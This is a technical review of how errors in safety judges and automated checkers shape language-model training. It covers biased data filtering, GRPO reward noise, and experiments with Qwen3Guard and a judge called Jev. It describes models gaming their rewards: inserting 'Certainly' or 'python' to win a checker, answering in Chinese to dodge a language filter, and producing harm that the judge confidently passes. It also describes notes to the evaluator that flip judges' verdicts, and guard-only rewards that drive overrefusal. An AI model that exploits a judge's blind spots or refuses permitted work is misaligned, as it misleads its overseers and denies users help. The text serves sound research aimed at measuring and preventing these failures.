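Researchers saw the effects of deleting harmless text before overrefusal became a familiar problem in chatbots. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages whose creators had removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. This filtering removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures are approximate because a statistical model estimated the dialects. Only about 31% of the removed pages were largely sexual, and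 others were about medicine, science, law and politics.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested how filtering affects a trained model, which the study above did not do. They scored C4 documents with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, filtered them at three thresholds, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on what remained. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

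The decline was uneven across groups. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and predictions of it worsened the most. Predictions of African American English, already poorer than those of White-aligned English, also worsened more. Less training data would make a model worse in general, but it wouldn't by itself explain these differences between groups. Some of the deleted text really was toxic, though, so false alarms may not account for all of the decline.

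Filtering also made the classifier's flags less reliable. After strong detoxification, human raters judged that most of the outputs Perspective API scored as very likely to be toxic were not toxic. With the strictest training filter, 30% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A second round of filtering with the same classifier would therefore remove a lot of harmless text about gay people.

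Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, report a result closer to overrefusal. They tested four ways to make GPT-2 less toxic, one of which was further training on comments that people had labelled nontoxic. Crowdworkers compared how the models continued tweets in African American English, and found that all four detoxified versions tended to stray from the topic more than the original did. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labels, because annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities. They argue that a model that learns to avoid toxicity therefore also learns to avoid the dialect and mentions of minorities.

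Later studies found similar patterns in newer filters. For *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups more underrepresented. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which tests 16 automated filters, reports that African American language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in modern open datasets. In the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged 30.1% of sentences that mentioned women and 19.4% of those that mentioned men. Qwen3Guard flagged 56.5% and 42.1%, respectively.

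The 2026 audit involved no model training, so the best evidence that a biased filter makes a model worse at text about minorities is still from 2021. That evidence comes from models that predicted text rather than following instructions. They didn't refuse anything, and poor prediction is at most related to overrefusal.

### A test that separates the causes

A developer whose model refuses too much can find out how far the judge is responsible by extending the comparison used for missed harm to four trained versions. People first label all the data, which identifies the judge's errors. The developer then adds each kind of error to the clean data separately. For the running example, the four datasets would be:

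| Training data | Safe responses | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned by people | 9,000 | 0 |
| Clean data with only the misses restored | 9,000 | 110 |
| Clean data with only the false alarms restored | 8,550 | 0 |
| Filtered by the judge | 8,550 | 110 |

To restore the false alarms, the developer deletes the 450 safe responses that the judge wrongly flagged. If the judge's labels set the training targets instead, they replace 450 good answers with refusals. The developer should train all four versions for the same number of steps, so that those with smaller datasets don't also get less training.

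Suppose the original model refuses 2% of harmless test prompts, a version trained on human-cleaned data refuses 5%, and a version trained on the same data with only the false alarms put back refuses 8%. Three points of the increase come from correctly labelled data and three from false alarms. A better judge could remove only the three points caused by false alarms. To reduce the other three, the developer would need matched harmless examples, different refusal wording or something like the contrastive stage.

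Attack success likewise measures the effect of misses. The developer should record both attack success and refusals for every version, because the two errors can hide each other's effects. A harmful answer that the judge misses is also an example of answering a risky question, so it may reduce refusals while false alarms increase them. The version trained on judge-filtered data could then refuse no more often than the one trained on clean data, even though both errors had affected it.

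The number of test prompts needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 8% takes about 1,055 harmless prompts per model version. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, enough to reliably detect only a rise from 5% to about 12%. Attack success rates often start higher, and detecting a rise from 20% to 23% would take about 2,940 harmful prompts per version. Giving every version the same prompts and comparing the replies prompt by prompt usually reduces the number of prompts needed.

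Each version again needs several training runs with different random seeds. The test prompts should include the topics where the judge makes most of its false alarms. If those false alarms are mainly about drug doses, a general benchmark with three or four dose questions could miss the problem.

None of the studies cited here includes this four-way comparison. Choi and colleagues' comparison of filters came closest, but it didn't separate the effects of misses from those of false alarms. Lu, Xue, Kim and their colleagues show that overrefusal can arise without a judge's errors, but they don't show how much those errors add to it.

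## What happens when the verdict is the reward

A filter judges responses that already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses at every step, and the judge's verdicts influence what it writes next. If a judge passes harmful instructions whenever they appear in a story, a filter using that judge lets through any such stories already in the data, but a model trained on its verdicts can learn to write more of them. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate can therefore change during training even though the judge stays the same.

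Random errors give the model no pattern to learn, so their effect is easier to calculate.

### How random errors slow training

*Rate or Fate?* derives the effect for GRPO. Take one prompt, and let *p* be the share of the model's responses that are harmful. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, safe responses average 1 − *f* and harmful ones *m*, so the overall average is

$$q = (1-p)(1-f) + pm = (1-f) - Jp$$

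Because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by σ, which gives these average advantages:

$$A_{\text{safe}} = \frac{(1-f)-q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{m-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

The gap between them is *J*/σ.

To see how this gap changes *p*, write the model's tendency to respond harmfully as a single number *z*, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Each response moves *z* by its advantage times the slope of its log-probability. That slope is 1 − *p* for a harmful response and −*p* for a safe one. Averaging over both kinds gives

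$$\Delta z \propto p(1-p)\left(A_{\text{harmful}} - A_{\text{safe}}\right) = -p(1-p)\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

A small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. With learning rate η, the harmful share therefore follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether *p* rises or falls. If *J* is above zero, harmful responses disappear. If it is zero, the verdicts carry no information and *p* drifts. If it is below zero, the judge rewards harm more often than safety, and harmful responses replace safe ones.

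The judge in the running example has a *J* of 0.84, so its random errors would slow training without changing where it ends. *Rate or Fate?* gives the rule of thumb that a *J* of 0.5 doubles the number of steps, which implies about 1.2 times as many for this judge. Under the full equation, cutting the harm rate from 50% to 10% also takes 1.2 times as many steps as with a perfect judge, but going from 10% to 1% takes twice as many. With a perfect judge, σ shrinks as harm becomes rare, which magnifies the penalty on each remaining harmful response, but false alarms keep σ from shrinking.

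The derivation assumes small updates, averages over many responses, and a model that already gives some safe responses. It also leaves out the KL penalty, which many developers add to keep the model close to its starting version. With that penalty, the harm rate settles where the penalty balances the reward, and random errors in the judge raise that final rate because they weaken the reward's effect. If the penalty were strong enough that a perfect judge could only bring the harm rate from 10% to 4%, the judge in the running example would bring it to about 5.2%.

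*Rate or Fate?* also tests the theory on Python problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty and flipped verdicts from a program that ran unit tests. In this table, a miss is a wrong program that earned the reward, and a false alarm is a correct program that did not.

| J | *m* | *f* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
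| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction changes at zero, as predicted. Training stopped too early to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

In the two rows with a *J* of 0.3, misses did more damage than false alarms, and the paper warns developers against misses in particular. That advice may not suit safety training, where most responses are already safe. According to the equation, when 87% of answers are wrong, as they were at the start of this experiment, learning is about 2.3 times faster with the false alarms than with the misses. If only 5% of responses were bad, learning would be 3.7 times faster with the misses. Random false alarms would therefore probably slow safety training more than random misses.

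### The dispute over noise tolerance

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra computation can make up for a noisy checker (*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, ICML 2026 workshop). They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, varied the checker's random miss and false-alarm rates from 0 to 50%, and raised the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32. The extra answers improved accuracy but did not close the gap between models trained with noisy checkers and those trained with perfect ones.

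This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. The researchers used a KL penalty, with which the theory predicts a lasting gap, and they ran each setting only once. Generating more answers per problem is also different from training for more steps. In further runs, the larger model did better with 64 answers per problem and both error rates at 30% than with 4 answers and a perfect checker, so more computation did compensate for the errors, but it took sixteen times as many answers.

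Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false alarms hurt more than misses, but their fitted equations don't support this. For the larger model, the equation predicts that accuracy rises by about 8 points with either a 30% miss rate or a 27% false-alarm rate, which suggests that the fit is unreliable. For the smaller model, the equation predicts a drop of 14 points with a 50% miss rate and 10 points with a 50% false-alarm rate.

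In other experiments, moderate random noise did little harm. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the same kind of maths problems. When the checker flipped 10% of its verdicts, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the normal improvement. A checker with the same noise kept only 57% of the possible gain when it was used to pick the best of 32 answers. Training is less affected because it averages over thousands of verdicts, whereas a single bad verdict can lead the checker to pick the wrong answer.

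*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that Qwen3 8B stayed within about one point of clean training on Python problems with up to 20% noise in the verdicts, and within about two points at 30%. The test set had only 90 problems, and the interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The main experiment also used a mild kind of noise, inverting the verdicts on a whole group of responses at once. An inverted group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, but the correct groups outnumber the inverted ones. Flipping verdicts on single responses or single tests at a rate of 10% gave a final score of 0.85 to 0.86, compared with 0.88 for clean training.

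Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on entirely wrong reference answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers, but some of those "wrong" answers were right. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found 8 right answers in a sample of 20, and a fuller check, mostly by language models, removed 16.4% of the data. After training on the rest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three benchmarks than after training on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. Wu, Zhang and colleagues add that the gains from random or incorrect rewards come mostly from Qwen2.5 models, which were already strong at mathematics.

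Real labelling mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

These results don't contradict *Rate or Fate?*, because a wrong reference answer causes the same error every time the problem comes up, rather than random errors. The checker rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. For that problem *f* is 1, so *J* equals −*m*, which is negative if the model ever gives the listed wrong answer. A dataset can have a high average *J* and still contain many such problems. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the wrong answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily repeat them. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong data than on the correct data.

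### Errors that follow a rule

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check every answer exactly. Training ran for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 problems per step. They added one rule at a time that made the checker wrong. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems.

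| Error in the checker | Kind of error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | – | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers | Random false alarms | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers | Random misses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | Systematic false alarms | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | Systematic misses | 69.2% | 54.3% |
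| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Systematic misses | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Systematic misses | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false alarms mostly just delayed training. The models first learned to avoid the formula marker and then improved almost as usual. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only caused a delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. But a model can't always avoid false alarms. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the model gets no useful signal there and can at best plateau.

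Systematic misses caused the plateaus. When the checker accepted answers within a set distance of the right one, its miss rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the reward no longer pushed the model to become more accurate. In the "Certainly" case, the models put that word before mostly correct working and stopped improving for the same reason.

Accuracy collapsed with the word "python". The models wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, rather than just inserting the word into a normal answer.

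The theory doesn't predict this collapse. The "python" rule never rejects a right answer, so *f* is 0 and *J* can't fall below zero, yet the models ended up far worse than they started. The equation for *p* assumes that the checker treats all wrong answers alike. The equation also treats each kind of answer as separate, but a language model that learns a style on one problem will use it on others, including those it used to solve.

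The pattern held in three repeated runs, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model gave the same three outcomes. Some systematic misses were too hard to exploit. When the checker accepted any answer of a certain length, the miss rate usually stayed below 0.3 and training was only delayed.

### Why J before training does not predict the result

"Certainly" and "python" both earn the reward for any answer, so the difference must come from the behaviour that goes with each word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern *t*:

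$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[A_{\text{true}}(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\right]$$

Here *A*_true is the advantage an output *y* would get from a perfect checker, and the average covers only the outputs that contain the pattern. Suppose half the answers in every group are right, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If 3 of 10 answers containing a phrase are right, the phrase has a conditional advantage of (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4. A negative value means outputs with the pattern are worse than average.

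The researchers then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs show how frequency and conditional advantage combine:

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
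| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that correlated with good answers led to plateaus whether they were common or fairly rare, because the model learned them along with correct reasoning. Phrases that correlated with bad answers could ruin training if they were common, but the model tended to stop producing rarer ones before they became frequent.

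The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common, so the two checkers had nearly the same miss rate at the start. *J* was roughly 0.85 or higher for both, about the same as in the running example. But one model finished at 68% and the other at 2%.

A lower miss rate can even lead to a worse result. The researchers halved the range of wrong answers accepted by the checker that allowed near misses, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. This reduced the initial miss rate, but accuracy ended up lower, especially for OLMo, probably because the rule now pushed the model to over- or underestimate.

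The damage also depends on the starting model and on how consistent the error is. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that had ruined the other models did not affect it. When the checker accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit the error and training was close to normal. A judge that catches half of all harmful stories may therefore be much safer to train against than one that passes every story, even if their overall miss rates are equal.

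Egashira and colleagues also tried using the correct checker on some training steps. When they used it on one step in ten, models that would have plateaued still improved, but later. Preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the pattern that earned the easy reward and learned to combine it with correct answers, so the faulty checker's miss rate still rose to 1.

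Checkers used in practice can mislead in the same way. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accepted wrong answers but rejected about 14% of right ones, often because of their format. Checkers based on language models recognised more of the right answers, and some improved training by over three points. But the checker that the researchers trained themselves was easier to exploit during training than ready-made models, even though it was more accurate on a fixed test set. Strings of empty characters or garbled text fooled most of the model-based checkers.

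Plesner and colleagues saw a similar failure when a 4-billion-parameter model judged code. The trained model's true score peaked at 0.70 and fell to 0.65 while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.87, close to the 0.88 from running the tests. Both judges had false-alarm rates below 10% on the answers they saw, so a low false-alarm rate did not prevent the failure. Each result comes from a single run.

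### What carries over to safety

All of these experiments used arithmetic, mathematics, science questions or code, where a right answer is hard to produce, but a model can easily produce a safe response by refusing. Few judges will flag a plain refusal as harmful. Passing it is correct, so *J* doesn't count it as an error, yet the model can earn the full reward this way without helping anyone.

The derivation above shows what false alarms do when refusals always pass. Suppose that the model answers the nurse's question about morphine either with a straight answer or with a refusal, both safe, and let *a* be the share of straight answers. The judge flags a share *f* of the straight answers and none of the refusals. Straight answers then take the place of harmful responses in the equation, and *f* takes the place of *J*:

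$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{f}{\sigma}\,a^2(1-a)^2$$

If the safety verdict is the only reward and there is no KL penalty, any false-alarm rate *f* above zero eventually eliminates straight answers, and *f* only determines how fast. If 90% of responses are straight answers and the judge flags 5% of them, their share falls about a tenth as fast as a 10% harm rate falls under the judge in the running example. If it flags 80% of them, as in the drug-dose example, their share falls about 70% as fast as harm does. A perfect judge would reward both kinds of response equally, so it would not push the model away from straight answers, although refusals learned on harmful prompts could still spread to the nurse's question.

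So the finding that false alarms mostly cause delay is reassuring only about what the experiments measured. Qwen got around the rule against English by answering in Chinese. Its arithmetic recovered, but an English speaker could no longer read its working. A model can similarly avoid false alarms about drug doses by refusing to answer, which would count as a complete success on a test that measures only harmfulness.

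In Hou's experiment, one checker rewarded any answer in the right format, correct or not. The model reached 97% of the maximum reward but made only 16% to 30% of the normal improvement in accuracy. A safety judge likewise ignores whether a response is useful, so a high average reward can't show whether the model has become safer or has just started refusing.

The results on systematic misses should carry over more directly. If a judge passes every harmful story, such a story earns the same reward as a refusal, so the safety reward alone does not favor either one. Harm of this kind would tend to stay at about the same level. The danger is greater when developers also reward helpfulness, as they usually must to prevent the model from refusing everything. A harmful story that answers the request can then score higher than a refusal, which would train the model to write more such stories.

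A developer can look for this risk before training by grouping the misses found in an audit by features such as format, style or opening words. For each feature, the useful figures are how often the model already produces it, how often responses with it are harmful compared with the average, and how consistently the judge passes them. Common features that go with harm and almost always pass are the most concerning. The arithmetic results can't provide a safe threshold for any of these figures, and the audit won't show features that the model has not yet produced. Developers therefore also need to keep labelling samples during training and compare the true rates of harm and refusal with the judge's rewards, as experiments with real safety judges have begun to do.

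## Two experiments with safety judges as rewards

Two studies have trained chat models on the verdicts of real safety judges and checked the results with other judges. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, from October 2025, compares a reward for safety alone with one that also rewards helpfulness. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, from November 2026, Lee and colleagues tracked the harmful responses that a judge kept passing as training continued.

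### When only safety earns a reward

The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that can either reason in writing before it answers or answer immediately. The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise.

The training prompts were all harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, from a dataset called WildJailbreak. The team sampled eight responses to each prompt and dropped the prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because equal rewards teach the model nothing. That left about 6,700 examples for the mode without written reasoning. These are the results in that mode:

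| | Before training | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Safe responses, according to a large Qwen model | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Win rate on general chat (Arena-Hard) | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 19.1% | 19.5% | 18.2% |

The guard-only model could have learned to refuse this much even if Qwen3Guard had never raised a false alarm. Suppose the model can respond to a harmful request by refusing or by giving a careful answer, one that offers background but no usable instructions. If 20% of its careful answers give away too much, a perfect judge passes every refusal and 80% of the careful answers, so the average reward is 1 for refusals and 0.8 for careful answers. In the equation for the nurse's straight answers, that gap of 0.2 has the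 same effect as a false-alarm rate of 20%. The reward gave no credit for helpfulness, so nothing offset that gap. Every training prompt was also harmful, so refusing was never a mistake during training.

False alarms may have added to the effect, since the reward counted "controversial" text as unsafe, but the Qwen Team did not measure them.

The refusal rate is hard to interpret because the test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, and the Qwen Team doesn't say whether the rate covers all of them or only the harmless ones. If it covers all of them, a model that refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one would have a rate of 90.5%, and the guard-only model refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts, or 64%. If it covers only the harmless ones, the guard-only model refused nearly all of them. Its scores in general chat and maths barely changed,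 so a developer who relied on ordinary benchmarks would have missed the problem.

#### Adding a price for refusing

The hybrid reward uses a helpfulness score, *H*, from a separate model called WorldPM:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, H) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, H) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ H & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A refusal is now better than harm but worse than almost any safe attempt to help, even on a harmful prompt.

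False alarms still matter under this reward. Suppose a straight answer to the nurse has a helpfulness score of 2. It earns 2 when Qwen3Guard passes it and −10 when Qwen3Guard wrongly flags it, while a refusal earns −5. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, straight answers average 1.4, well above refusals. With the 80% rate for drug doses in the running example, they average −7.6, so the model does better by refusing. The break-even rate is 58%, so the hybrid reward still favors straight answers when false alarms are occasional, but not when Qwen3Guard makes a large systematic error on one topic.

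The hybrid model refused less often than the original and scored much safer with both judges. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the judges' scores for the hybrid model differ by 11.6 points, compared with 0.3 points for the guard-only model, which mostly refuses. The stricter judge also isn't fully independent of Qwen3Guard, because the Qwen Team used a version of the same large model to help label Qwen3Guard's training data.

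Other developers have rewarded helpfulness in different ways. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI reward that is high only when a response is both safe and helpful. Unsafe responses get no reward, and safe but unhelpful ones get little. Offering a safe alternative counts as helping, so it earns more than just refusing a harmful request. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses different rewards for different prompts. Responses to harmful prompts are scored for safety, and responses to harmless or ambiguous ones are scored for doing the task. This gave a better balance between safety and refusals than scoring every prompt with one preference model. Lee and colleagues split their prompts in a similar way.

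### Checking Jev before training

Jev, which TypeSafe launched in September 2026, returns only probabilities. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured a median response time of 0.15 seconds and a price of about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, 1/277 of GPT-6's price. Reinforcement learning needs many judgments. Each run by Lee and colleagues produced 76,800 responses, and the judge calls for a run with the basic probability reward cost about $2.

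Lee and colleagues checked the judge in four stages:

1. Before training, choose the question and a confidence threshold.
2. Test the judge on responses that people have labelled.
3. During training, measure the harm that the judge passes.
4. Have people audit responses from the end of training.

The study fixed only the rule for the threshold in advance and drew its other criteria from its results, so it is better as a demonstration of the procedure than as a test of it.

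Jev gives the probability *p* that a response is harmful, and its confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The researchers set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which 95% of the confident verdicts on 100 labelled responses were right. Jev therefore passes a response confidently when *p* is below 0.07. A confident miss is a harmful response that Jev confidently passes.

All 30 misses out of 267 in the earlier comparison with Llama Guard 3 were of this kind. On the same test, Jev made no confident false alarms among about 1,340 harmless responses. But it was unsure about 19.4% of the responses, and a harmless response in that group can still get a high *p* and lose much of its reward.

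Jev's misses are consistent with reasonably accurate probabilities. They made up 2–3% of its confident passes, about what one would expect when it gives each of these responses a harm probability below 7%. Its average calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.014, compared with 0.049 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.056 for WildGuard. Even a well-calibrated judge can pass many harmful responses if it screens enough responses overall.

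Raising the threshold to 0.99 would cut the confident misses to five, but 63% of all responses would then count as unsure. Updating Jev did not help either. Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 labelled items with the next version, for 14 cents, and found 29 confident misses and again no confident false alarms.

They also added sentences to harmful responses, including claims that the content was safe. These additions flipped at most 1.7% of Jev's "harmful" verdicts and none of its confident ones. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found the same judge much easier to manipulate when it compared two answers for quality. Adding a note to the evaluator to the worse answer reversed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts. Across 14 judges of this type, the rate ranged from 0% to 49%. Subramanian recommends measuring this rate before exposing such a judge to text from an optimiser, such as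 a model being trained with reinforcement learning.

### The share and the amount of passed harm

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO for 300 steps. Their pool of 12,000 prompts was 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% general instructions. The probability reward was 1 − *p* for responses to harmful prompts. For responses to other prompts, it was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal, and some runs added a helpfulness score, also from Jev.

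Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, decided which responses counted as harmful. They served only for measurement and never affected the reward. From their labels, the researchers calculated two figures for the harmful prompts:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{harmful responses}}, \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all responses}}$$

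The share is similar to the miss rate *m*, but counts only confident passes. The amount is the share multiplied by the harm rate. The share and the amount can move in opposite directions, as they did in one of the Llama runs with the probability reward. The table gives results per 10,000 responses to harmful prompts, using Qwen3Guard to classify which responses are harmful. The late period is the second half of training.

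| Reward and period | Harmful | Confidently passed | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first 50 steps | 1,030 | 148 | 14.3% | 1.48% |
| Probability, late | 300 | 54 | 18.1% | 0.54% |
| Yes/no, first 50 steps | 1,710 | 241 | 14.1% | 2.41% |
| Yes/no, late | 1,650 | 393 | 23.9% | 3.93% |

With the probability reward, harm that Jev caught or was unsure about fell by 72%, and harm that it confidently passed fell by 64%. Confidently passed harm therefore made up a larger share of the harm that remained. Lee and colleagues call this "concentration" and reserve "escape" for cases where the model produces more confidently passed harm than before.

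In all 11 runs with Jev's probability as the reward, the amount fell by Qwen3Guard's labels, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. The share rose in nine of the runs. By gpt-oss's labels, the amount fell in 10 of the 11. These results are better than the arithmetic experiments with systematic misses might suggest, since the checker's miss rate in those experiments often rose to nearly 1. But 300 steps is a short run, and a judge's misses on real text are less consistent than those of a rule such as accepting every answer that contains a particular word.

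### Probability rewards and yes/no rewards

In two further Llama runs, the researchers kept Jev as the judge but rounded its verdict, giving a reward of 1 if *p* was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points, the only significant increases in the study by Qwen3Guard's labels. But attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, succeeded only about 16% of the time, down from 28.7% before training, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have accepted the reward.

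One likely reason is that rounding removes small differences that GRPO can use. Suppose four responses to a harmful prompt have *p* at 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.06, and the last is a harmful response that the judge confidently missed. The yes/no reward gives all four 1, so the model learns nothing from them. The probability reward gives them 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.94. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the harmful response gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if the judge had caught it. On Llama, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had identical rewards in the yes/no runs, compared with 70–75% in the corresponding probability runs.

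The same magnification can work against a harmless answer. If a model's straight answer to the nurse gets a *p* of 0.06 and its refusals get 0.01, the judge has correctly and confidently passed them all, yet a reward of 1 − *p* still pushes the model towards refusing. Lee and colleagues avoided this by not scoring for harm on prompts labelled harmless.

With the yes/no reward, the amount of passed harm rose mainly on health prompts. It went up by 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental-health prompts, and by 1.1 and 1.2 points on other prompts, which was not significant. The researchers split the prompts this way only after seeing the results, and gpt-oss did not confirm the difference. Still, the developer of a hospital chatbot would want to check for this difference.

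A probability reward is not enough to rule out escape. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, the amount stayed near 0.2% by Qwen3Guard's labels. By gpt-oss's labels, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, a significant change, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Guard models tend to label responses that open like a refusal as safe, which *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) links to their training data. A guard model used for measurement may therefore miss the same harm as the one used for the reward. Nobody checked these responses by hand, so the result is only a warning sign of escape.

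### How much of the passed harm was real

For the human audit, two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. By the final human label, eight of the 60 were harmful (13.3%, interval 5% to 23%). Of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe, two were harmful. Qwen3Guard's reference labels therefore overstated the number of Jev's confident misses seven- to ninefold.

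If the one-in-nine ratio holds generally, the rate late in these runs is about 0.1% of responses rather than about 1%. But the audit also found two harmful responses that both judges had rated safe. After reweighting, these represent only 0.1% of the responses both judges rated safe, but that group contains nearly all responses. Harm that both judges missed could therefore be about as common as the harm the audit confirmed among flagged responses, though an estimate based on two cases is very rough.

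The audit found 10 confident misses. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and two much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught the same one. Some of these misses may be cases where the judges were right, or where no answer is clearly right, so they are weak evidence that even the best models can't recognize this kind of harm. The annotators hardly agreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.21, compared with 0.786 in the CourtGuard study, and only one of the two labeled the response harmful in each of the 10 cases. The final label usually followed one designated annotator. Counting a response as harmful if either annotator said so would raise the 13.3% to 33.3% and reduce the overstatement to threefold.

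### Overrefusal without false alarms

Lee and colleagues tested the final models on HarmBench, OR-Bench-Hard and AlpacaEval. OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,319 prompts that models tend to refuse unnecessarily. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares each model's answers with the original model's. Every entry after training shows results from two runs with different random seeds.

| Model and reward | Attack success (HarmBench) | Refusals (OR-Bench-Hard) | Preferred to original (AlpacaEval) |
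|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, before training** | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Probability, with helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Yes/no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Probability, with referral | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17.0%, 26.2% |
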